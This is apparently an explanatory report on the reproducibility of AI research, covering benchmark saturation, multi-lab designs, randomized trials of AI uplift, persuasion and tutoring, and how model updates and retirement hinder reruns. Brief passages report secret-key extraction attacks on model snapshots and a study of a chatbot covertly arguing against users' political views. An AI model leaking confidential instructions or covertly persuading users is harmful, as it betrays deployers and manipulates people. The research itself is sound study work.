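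BIG-bench is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 researchers collected 23 of its tasks on which models had not yet matched the average human rater. They showed in the same paper that one existing model could pass that mark on 17 of them when asked to reason step by step. By 2025 leading models scored so high on this subset that Google DeepMind replaced its tasks with harder ones. Humanity's Last Exam is following a similar course. Every model scored below 10% when the exam appeared, and ten months later Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools, a figure now a year old.

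### How close these projects come to a multi-lab study

| Project | Independent teams | Advance plan | Common protocol | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama pilot, 2024 | Three, which then debugged together | None registered | Partly | Yes, including the disagreement |
| Multilingual test, 2025 | One ran most tests | Shared guidelines | Yes | Yes, but scores not tied to named models |
| Cybersecurity agents, 2025 | Three, varying different settings | Shared baseline | Yes | Yes, but models anonymous |
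| Singapore–Korea, 2026 | Two, with one shared judge | Shared scenarios and criteria | Partly | Yes, but models anonymous |
| OpenAI–Anthropic, 2025 | One per test | None described | No | Yes, by both companies |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | Many authors, no required retest | Fixed questions, no hypothesis | Questions only | Developers choose which scores to report |

The Singapore–Korea study comes closest to a preregistered multi-lab study. To make it one, the institutes would mainly need to file the scenarios, criteria and exclusion rules publicly before the first run and commit to publishing whatever they found. All the projects in the table published something, but that is different from committing to publish before anyone knows the results.

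The institutes would also need to name the models they test. Anonymity may make it easier for them to publish unflattering results, but outsiders can't rerun a test on "Model B" or tell whether its provider has since changed or withdrawn it.

The network has moved some way towards planning evaluations in advance. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin. Under the guidance, scoring should be the same for every model, but evaluators may need to adapt prompts and settings to get each model's best performance. They should record every such change and its effect.

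The organizers could register a test publicly without revealing the questions. They could publish the hypotheses and scoring rules and register a digital fingerprint of the questions, which would let them prove later that nobody had altered them. Published questions could enter the training data of later models, so NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private.

### One success, a success rate and a failure

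One could object that capability results don't need replication. If a model solves a hard problem once, it can solve it, even if a second team fails to reproduce the result.

One verified success is generally enough to show that a model *can* do something. Other researchers need to check that the answer is correct, that it was not in the training data, that no person supplied the crucial step and that the model did not guess. A correct answer to one multiple-choice question with four options shows almost nothing, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent's recovery of a hidden string from a computer is much better evidence. A second team can help by examining the original run, and ten laboratories do not need to repeat the experiment.

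A claim that a model does something *reliably* is a claim about a rate, so a single success is very weak evidence for it. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. In the cybersecurity exercise, Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model F did so on 45. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 26%. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure.

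One laboratory can easily do those runs, but the Singapore–Korea comparison showed that the rate can change when another team builds the test. Claims of reliability therefore need several independent set-ups as well as many runs.

The hardest claim to establish is that a model cannot do something, because a failure may come from the test. Both models failed one Intercode puzzle on all ten attempts. Seah and colleagues found that the agent's virtual machine had failed to download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. In another puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Keyword searches are crude, and the models could sometimes work around the faults, but the scores probably understated the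 models' abilities.

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations. Model E used up its computing allowance on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder puzzle set, which suggested that it needed more. But doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate, so the limit was probably not why it failed.

Adding teams helps most when testing a claim that a model can't do something, provided that the teams try different approaches. Such a claim should be judged by the teams' best result, which shows what the model can do, rather than by their average. On SQuAD2.0, the average of the three institutes' scores was about five points below what the US team had already achieved. But the best of many noisy results will partly reflect luck, so the organizers should rerun the winning set-up on new tasks before they report its score.

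A developer who wants to claim that a model lacks some ability could register the task, tools and computing limit, then pay outside teams to try to prove the claim wrong. One verified success under those conditions would refute it. If every team failed, the claim would hold only for the methods and resources they had tried.

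## Randomized trials of people working with AI

Capability tests measure what a model does when researchers operate it. Measuring how access to a model changes people's work or opinions requires human participants, so additional teams can again help recruit them.

### The AI replication games

The fullest example so far is the AI replication games, seven one-day events held between February and November 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes how 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams to check published social science with or without ChatGPT.

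At each event, the organizers randomly grouped participants who used the same statistical software into teams of about three, then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT in any way they liked. AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. They uploaded the article, data and code and could ask for a summary, but they could not read the material themselves and could run only code that ChatGPT had supplied.

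Teams received an article with its data and code at nine in the morning and had seven hours to work on it. They tried to reproduce a few results selected by the organizers, searched for coding errors, and proposed and ran up to two robustness checks, additional analyses that test how much a result depends on the original method. The organizers used 12 articles in which they had already found errors that were not public. Every participant became a co-author regardless of their team's performance, and there were no cash rewards.

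| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 | 32 | 13 |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good check | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Proposed two good checks | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| Reported running at least one good check | 31 | 33 | 20 |

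### Planned and exploratory results

The organizers preregistered their analyses on May 2, 2024, after a pilot event in Toronto. The published totals appear to include the pilot teams, so the organizers had probably seen a small part of the data before preregistering. The preregistration covered the three tasks, and the paper marks later additions as exploratory.

The gap in reproduction between AI-led and human-only teams is the most secure of the planned comparisons. After adjusting for event, software and team make-up, AI-led teams were 59 percentage points less likely to succeed. AI-assisted and human-only teams did about equally well, but this comparison had little chance of showing a benefit from AI because 94% of human-only teams succeeded. The organizers had selected results that they could reproduce themselves with only minor changes, such as correcting file paths.

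The 37% success rate of AI-led teams partly reflects how ChatGPT worked in 2024. The articles' code was in Stata or R, but ChatGPT's built-in workspace ran Python, and AI-led teams had instructions to try it first. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a lower bound on what AI could do.

A more surprising but less certain finding is that AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, meaning those that could affect an article's claims, than human-only teams. The difference in the main analysis was 1.02 errors (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74), and the unadjusted difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Human-only teams that used Stata also found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the human-only advantage may not extend to other software or articles. The cause is unclear, but researchers who cared about reproducibility may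 have tried harder without AI, or AI-assisted teams may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT.

AI-led teams were also less likely to propose good robustness checks and to report running them. Human-only and AI-assisted teams were almost indistinguishable on these outcomes.

In exploratory analyses, teams missed an average of about 85% of the errors that the organizers already knew about. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, though they were no more likely to report errors that did not exist. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but the evidence was weak. In focus groups, AI-led participants described long debugging loops and growing frustration, but they already knew the main results, which may have affected their memories.

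### What 103 teams could and could not supply

The games were a single experiment with the participating teams as its subjects, not 103 replications. One group of organizers chose the articles, judged the errors and robustness checks, and analyzed the data. If they had misjudged what counts as a major error, having many teams would not have corrected the mistake.

The teams did supply skilled participants. Few institutions could find 288 people able and willing to spend a day working through another researcher's Stata or R code. The teams also wrote their own prompts, and the organizers found limited overlap in the wording. The AI-led result therefore averages over many ways of instructing ChatGPT, much as a many-design study averages over experiments.

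ChatGPT went through six versions during the study, but every event also included human-only teams, so the AI teams could be compared with people who did the same tasks on the same day. The pooled estimate is fair in this sense, although it describes a mixture of versions that nobody can now use.

With only about five AI-led teams per event, the games could not show how much the updates mattered. An exploratory analysis found that AI-led teams did not visibly improve relative to human-only teams over the first five events, and that the gap was slightly smaller at the last one. With a true success rate of 37%, the standard error of the rate at one event would be √(0.37 × 0.63 / 5), or about 22 percentage points, so the analysis could easily have missed a large improvement from one version to the next.

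All the AI teams used ChatGPT, so the results are not direct evidence about other companies' products. A future event could randomly assign teams to several products, but it would need more participants to estimate each effect equally well.

Compliance in the AI-led condition could not be fully verified, because the ChatGPT transcripts that teams handed over would not show whether someone had opened the article on another screen. Any cheating probably raised the AI-led success rate, so it can't explain the poor result. Awarding co-authorship regardless of performance reduced the temptation to cheat, but it may also have reduced effort.

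The last event took place in November 2024, but Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues published in June 2026. By then, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had reported on much newer systems.

### One research team and 31,000 papers

A large trial does not always need many teams. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers revise their papers after receiving comments from a language model. The seven authors ran the whole experiment themselves.

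The researchers collected papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January and June 2024 and randomly assigned each paper to a treatment or control group within its field. Authors in the treatment group received an email with a link to a private page containing an AI-generated review, alternative titles and a grammar check, all produced by one fixed procedure. Authors in the control group received nothing. The researchers dropped papers that already had a revised version when the feedback went out, leaving 31,020 papers and 45,466 authors in 133 countries and regions.

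Over the following month, the treatment group averaged 0.044 revisions per paper and the control group 0.039. The emails increased revisions by 12.55%, but this was only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, the estimated share of AI-generated text in later abstracts was 0.150 in the treatment group and 0.142 in the control group, a relative increase of 5.29%. Both differences were significant at the 5% level.

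The randomization makes it likely that the emails caused the extra revisions, but some authors may have revised simply because an email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but decided against it because recipients might treat it as spam. They argue that the later rise in AI use is evidence that the content of the feedback mattered. This is suggestive, but an email offering AI feedback might also advertise AI tools to people who never read the comments. The number of revisions is also weak evidence of whether the papers improved.

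The effects were significant among authors from places where English is not an official language and among less established authors, but not among the others. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that AI feedback helps those with less access to human critique. That interpretation needs a direct test of the difference between the groups, because a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant one in another can arise by chance. The main text doesn't mention a preregistration, which would have shown whether the researchers chose these four comparisons in advance.

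Additional teams would have been useful here for designing other feedback systems. If ten teams had each built a system, and each system had served a tenth of the treated papers, the average effect would have had about the same sampling error but would have described AI feedback more generally instead of one procedure. Estimates for the individual systems would have been poor, however, because with about 1,550 papers each, their standard errors would have been roughly 0.005 revisions, as large as the effect itself.

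Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, show that two researchers can run a substantial trial when the participants can be ordinary people recruited online. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Human-AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker and better text, while human-human teams produced better images. If only people count as workers, a human-human pair made about a third more ads than a human-AI pair, so an AI partner contributed less than a second person would have. Repeating the protocol in ten laboratories would not settle whether an employer should care about output per worker or output per pair.

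### Persuasion, companionship and learning

Trials of AI's social effects have become larger and more international, and researchers now often preregister them. But nearly every trial discussed here was run by just one research group, including several that covered more than one country.

One of the most informative trials concerns political persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation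 with a chatbot that openly argued against the user's view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that just touches zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a calculation the researchers had not preregistered, these effects corresponded to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a specific proposal.

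Most earlier experiments had measured only open persuasion. If 30 laboratories had repeated such an experiment, they might all have found an effect near 0.36, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence that everyday chatbots are dangerous. But they would have agreed because they shared a design in which people are paid to have a political argument. A many-design study would have been more likely to reveal this limitation, if at least one team thought to test ordinary use.

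Low exposure explains only part of the small effect. Just 60% of the treatment group had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. If the treatment affected only those people, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still far below 0.36.

Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story and suggestions for conversation topics to the platform. Everyone received the same additions, which kept the comparison fair. Three researchers with their own platform could make that change quickly, but a large consortium would have had to agree on it and introduce it everywhere at once.

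Persuasion researchers can also vary the model or the country without adding teams. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one group divided 2,012 participants among five language models and five ways of presenting books. The share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% depending on the presentation, compared with 20% expected by chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments by one group, in which participants argued with either an AI or a live human persuader.

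A research group led by Lin ran election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes the persuasive effect as robust across the three countries, while an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that it was weaker in the United States. Both statements can be true, but the experiments concerned different elections, so nationality may not explain the difference. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could include only seven studies, too few to separate the influence of the model, the topic and the country.

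Studies of AI companionship seem to conflict. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 new university students texted a random fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Yet Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least over a day or a week.

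Each result came from one research group, with its own chatbot, participants and measure of loneliness. The student trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 99 people per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations between the chatbot and the journal, but would usually have missed a difference half that size. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), also by a single research group, preregistered seven hypotheses about three weeks of use, but preregistration does not make its design comparable with the others. A multi-lab study would be worthwhile here. Several laboratories could randomly assign people to the same chatbot, journaling and human-contact conditions, and measure both momentary and lasting loneliness.

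*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that increased chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation. The researchers did not assign people to use chatbots, so the study provides weaker evidence about cause than the short trials do, even though it was larger and longer.

In education, the closest approach to a multi-lab study is a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams in English schools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 small trials, each run by a teacher, though one research group designed the study and analyzed the results. Software randomly assigned individual students to use either Medly or their usual revision for four weeks. The trials began with an average of only about 24 students each,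 too few to be informative alone. Across all the trials, the estimated effect was 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But almost a third of the 929 students did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the control group than the Medly group.

Harrison and colleagues call an AI tutor a "moving intervention" and propose repeating such trials as the product changes. Small trials are quick enough for this, but detecting a difference between two versions takes more data than detecting the effect of one. Two trials as precise as this one would have an 80% chance of distinguishing two versions only if their effects differed by about 0.30, which is almost as large as the tutor's whole benefit.

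Other learning trials are harder to combine. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares trials that later tested students without AI help, including 839 students of mathematics in Turkey, 759 students of English in Nigeria and 334 students of economics in Berlin. These trials differ in country, subject and software all at once, so a difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) adds a trial with 165 students in five British schools. Students were more likely to solve new problems after help from the AI (66.2%) than after help from human tutors alone (60.7%). Because the companies that supplied the tutor and the teaching platform ran this trial, an independent team would be particularly valuable.

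A study in several countries can at least increase the sample. On one measure in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), the estimated effect of a chatbot was 0.095, 0.086 and 0.116 standard deviations in three countries. None was significant alone, but the pooled effect of 0.097 was. Spreading the same number of people over more countries makes each country's estimate less precise. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) had 1,100 participants in ten countries, but only 100 in each country except the United States. If half of those 100 received each version of a chatbot, the standard error for one country would be 0.20 standard deviations, so only large differences between countries would be clear. The researchers had also planned to include China, but the model was unavailable there.

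### What researchers who run uplift studies report

Published reports of uplift studies, which test how AI access changes people's performance, often leave out practical difficulties, especially when the task is sensitive. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led group interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025.

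The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology or biological risk. The median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Nine had been published, and the researchers did not expect to publish three others because of security or commercial concerns. Paskov and colleagues invited 53 people to be interviewed, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how companies run their own trials.

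Interviewees repeatedly complained that models changed during a study. One who worked on cybersecurity said that a model began refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available. Researchers often could not tell which version their participants were using.

It was also hard to keep control groups from using AI. A person in a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug elsewhere, but someone asked to work without AI can open a chatbot in another window, and search engines and programming tools increasingly include AI anyway. Researchers also disagreed about what a control group should have, since comparing AI with internet search measures something different from comparing it with expert help.

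Participants' skill with AI also changes. One interviewee from an AI company expected a novice to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning to use it. Two trials of the same model can therefore give different results if the public has become better at using AI between them. Another interviewee pointed out that studies often test what people can do with AI today, although the decisions they are meant to inform depend on what people will be able to do in a few years.

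Paskov and colleagues collected nine groups of remedies. They include

- shared libraries of tasks and agreed control conditions;
- training participants in AI use, or recording their skill before assigning them to groups;
- access to fixed model versions for the length of a study;
- blocking AI websites for the control group, and letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty; and
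- using a product's gradual release to compare people who receive it earlier and later.

These remedies have drawbacks. For example, a shared task library makes results easier to compare, but researchers may settle on tasks that are easy to measure and unlike real work. The interviews also show only what practitioners think would help, not whether it does.

### Which problems more teams would solve

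Small samples are the clearest reason to use more teams. A trial with the median sample of 110 people, split equally between two groups, has about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If four laboratories each recruit 110 people and pool their data, the chance rises to about 88%, provided the effect is the same in all of them. Pooling matters most for studies of specialists such as biologists and lawyers, because one institution can rarely recruit many of them.

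More teams can also broaden the range of users and tasks, but only if the organizers ask for variety. Variety matters most in studies of misuse, because finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on another.

Adding laboratories does not stop control groups from using AI. Suppose AI raises performance by 0.40 standard deviations, everyone in the treatment group uses it, and 30% of the control group does too. The expected difference between the groups is then 0.40 × (1 − 0.30), or 0.28 standard deviations. A larger study would estimate this difference more precisely but would still understate the benefit of using AI.

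Running the trial in several laboratories can make the problem harder to recognize. If 10% of the control group cheats by using AI at one site and 50% at another, the expected differences between the treatment and control groups are 0.36 and 0.20. Analysts might attribute this variation to culture or skill, although AI helped its users equally at both sites. Each laboratory therefore needs to measure AI use in both groups by the same method.

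Participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder or trust it more. Every laboratory has this problem, so agreement between laboratories does not remove it.

Model updates cause more problems as a project grows. A four-week trial at one site may fall between two updates, but a project that opens new sites over nine months probably won't. The replication games show a partial solution, which is that every site should recruit its treatment and control groups at the same time and record the model version for each participant. An update will then change the treatment, but the two groups will still be comparable. Starting all the sites in the same week would be better still, though every laboratory would have to be ready at once.

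Adding teams also makes secrecy harder. Seven of the 16 studies covered in the interviews examined worst-case misuse to some extent, and every additional laboratory would need access to sensitive tasks and results. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for outside advisory boards and different levels of access, so that a few reviewers could examine details withheld from the public.

They also call on public and charitable funders to support trials of several models and shared infrastructure, since no single organization has much reason to pay for them. The software behind the Medly trial already provides part of this infrastructure in simple form. It assigned students to groups, checked the data that teachers entered and ran a standard analysis for each class. A version for uplift studies could also record the exact model used and any AI use in the control group, so that each new laboratory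 wouldn't have to solve the same problems again.

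## Records of AI models being changed and withdrawn

If the organizers of a trial record the exact model version, later researchers will know what the participants used. But they can repeat the trial exactly only if the provider still offers that version unchanged. They cannot do so if the provider alters the model while keeping its name, switches a general name such as "GPT-4o" to a newer snapshot, or retires the model.

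A switched default is the easiest of these to guard against, because researchers can request a dated snapshot instead of the general model name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had three snapshots at the time, and that the default could change with each release. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI models with "latest" in their names update silently. People who use a chat website usually can't choose a snapshot, which is how ChatGPT went through six versions during the AI replication games.

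Changes are harder to detect when a model's name stays the same. A chat product also contains hidden instructions, filters, search tools and sometimes a memory of the user's earlier conversations, and the provider can change any of these without changing the model. There is little direct evidence on whether providers alter dated snapshots. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a snapshot's outputs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) wanted to test that promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, but too few of the studies they examined named a snapshot.

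The teams in a many-team study could themselves check whether a model has changed by sending it the same test questions at the start and end of data collection. With 1,000 questions and a pass rate of about half, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is about 2.2 percentage points. The teams would then have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about six points. They could miss a smaller change, or one that affected only behavior the questions did not cover.

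### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early measurements come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both snapshots of each model were still available, so the results show how much behavior can change when a general model name moves from one snapshot to the next. They are not evidence that OpenAI altered a snapshot.

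Two of the tasks were mathematical. In one, the models judged whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime (half were). In the other, they counted the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Both prompts told the models to reason step by step.

| Model and task | Correct in March | Correct in June |
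|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prime numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4's scores fell largely because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. On the prime-number task, the June snapshot's average response was four characters, down from 638 in March, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. Without the instruction, the March snapshot had scored only 59.6%. Results on other tasks varied. For example, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions but did better on questions that required combining several facts.

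Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this, noting that the researchers had tested only primes, so a model would score 100% by always guessing "prime" and zero by always guessing "composite". On this account, all four snapshots were equally bad at the task, and only their guesses had changed.

The test with 500 composite numbers answers part of the objection, since a model that always gives the same answer can't score 84% on it. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* is still right on the broader point that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. A different prompt might have made the June snapshot reason as the March one did. Even so, a researcher who repeats a behavioral experiment by rerunning the original prompt will measure the model's behavior, not its capability.

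OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 snapshots, so anyone who wants to check those results has to rely on the prompts and responses that Chen and colleagues published.

### Vague names in later research

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested what can happen when a paper does not identify its model precisely. They rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts; the original paper had named the model only as GPT-4. Across three OpenAI models that could fit that name, accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%, and the share of hateful posts detected ranged from 41% to 82%. The three included GPT-4.1 and a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so the experiment is better evidence about vague names than about changes to a single product.

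In another experiment, which compared snapshots more directly, they told each model to keep a secret key confidential and then tried about 1,000 times to extract it. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%, a gap more than eight times its standard error. Two of the GPT-4o snapshots revealed it in 0.1% and 0.2% of attempts, a difference of roughly one successful attack, which is too small to be meaningful.

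Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Fifty-three described the model too vaguely for readers to identify it exactly, and none of those discussed the problem.

### How soon models retire

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, estimated how often retirement affects published work. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for articles published since 2022 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. GPT-4o extracted the model names from 61,077 abstracts. Two people checked 50 of the extractions and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. The researchers then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most used models.

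These models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version history. OpenAI's models made up 65.7%, so one company's retirement schedule affects much of the literature.

In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Open-weight models have no retirement date, so these mentions are all of closed commercial models, for which the share is about 54%. Among models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. By comparison, the Reproducibility Project took about three years.

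Only 2.9% of the mentions were of a model that had been retired before the paper appeared, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that mention it appeared after its retirement.

The study has several limits. The researchers read only abstracts, and a paper may identify its model more precisely elsewhere. They also excluded generic names such as "ChatGPT", which leaves out some of the worst-documented work. Many of the retirement dates were still in the future when the researchers collected them in July 2026, and providers can change their schedules. Most importantly, the figures measure lost access to models, and a finding doesn't become false when a provider retires the model it was based on.

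GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the three most-mentioned models, were due to shut down on October 23, 2026, and OpenAI no longer lists them among its upcoming shutdowns. The third, GPT-4o, had no retirement date in July, but in October OpenAI announced that its remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4o mini would shut down on January 14, 2027.

The 41.6% figure is therefore already too low. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini appeared in 1,426 paper-model pairs the researchers had counted as having no retirement date. About 72% of all pairs date from 2025 or early 2026. If the same share holds for these two models, about 1,030 more pairs now fall within two years of retirement, and the overall share rises to about 53%.

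Moving to a provider's recommended replacement may not help for long either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company advised users of its older image generators in June 2026 to switch to gpt-image-2. Five months later, it announced that gpt-image-2 would shut down in February 2027. OpenAI also releases new text models in quick succession. endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on September 29, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, seven weeks later.

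### Attempts to rerun published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun software engineering studies that had used commercial models. They examined 85 articles from two leading conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team ran each up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study.

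Angermeir and colleagues started with 69 studies and could run only five of them. Two of the five partly reproduced, and none fully did. The team uses "reproduction" and "replication" interchangeably, but these reruns were closer to replications with the original materials, because sending an old prompt to a model generates new data.

The largest discrepancy was in a study of translating programs from one programming language to another. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, but the reruns never exceeded 56%. Chance variation between runs can't explain the gap. However, the paper had not named a GPT-4 snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one and assemble the software for running the translated programs. The original figure may be wrong, or the reruns may have tested something different.

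Retired models caused problems in five of the 18 studies that had looked usable, while missing files and incompatible software versions each affected six. Of all 85 articles, 50 had no code or data, or had materials too incomplete to repair, so most of the studies would have been impossible to rerun even if OpenAI had kept every model available. The sample covers one field, one year and one provider, so the success rate may not apply elsewhere.

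Losing access to a model can also prevent researchers from diagnosing their own mistakes. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) measured whether models give the same outline of a prompt's rules when asked more than once. Sarkar finished measuring in June 2026 and found in August that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available, including four of the eight in its main results.

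An earlier version of the study called two families of Chinese models inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the test software timed out after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for models that reason at length before answering. By then the provider had withdrawn the models concerned, so Sarkar could not determine the cause and retracted the claim.

All of these were open models that Sarkar ran through a single commercial hosting service. Copies held elsewhere aren't deleted when the service drops a model, so other researchers may still be able to run some of them. But they could not be sure they had matched the original conditions, because Sarkar could not verify exactly which model files the service had used.

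### What each remedy preserves

| Remedy | What it makes possible later | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version name and date of use | Identifying the model | Using it after retirement |
| Archived prompts and raw answers | Recomputing and rescoring the results | Trying a new prompt |
| Saved copy of an open-weight model | Running old and new prompts | Observing a closed product |
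| Provider keeps the model's parameters | Running the model, if the provider agrees | Running it without permission |

An exact version name is easy to report, and every other remedy depends on it. Wolfrath and colleagues compare it to the lot numbers that clinical researchers report for drugs. But with the name alone, later researchers can only check whether they have the same model.

Archived answers preserve much more than a summary table does. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could use them to correct errors in the analysis after half of the main models were no longer available. Archives are less useful for trials of people, because a new participant can't hold a conversation with a saved transcript. They also need checking, since about half of the articles in the software engineering sample with a badge certifying that their materials were reusable did not meet its requirements a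 year later.

With open-weight models, researchers can ask the original model new questions if they keep the right file. Distributors often compress models so that they need fewer computing resources, and this can change their behavior. In the secret-key experiment, an uncompressed copy of the open-weight model CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 19% of attempts. A compressed copy from the same distributor revealed it in 63%, while another distributor's copy, nominally compressed to the same level, revealed it in 14%. Developers also update open models without changing their names, as Microsoft did with Phi-3 mini. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend storing a copy of the model and recording the download date, the hardware and the software.

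Even with the right file, a rerun rarely gives identical answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average across runs. That margin can be too strict for a very stable model. In three runs of one of their tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 out of 1. Two standard deviations is about 0.002, so a rerun that scored 0.516 would fail even though the difference has no practical importance. A better margin would be the smallest difference that would change the conclusion.

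### What providers promise

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retiring models restricts research, but said the cost of offering them to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. The promise covers storage and gives outside researchers no right to use the models. Thezvi adds in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company could arrange for someone else to take over the models if it ceased to exist.

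Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to paying users of its chat service and to developers who request it. The company says it intends to grant these requests liberally, but it has not committed to keeping every future model available after retirement.

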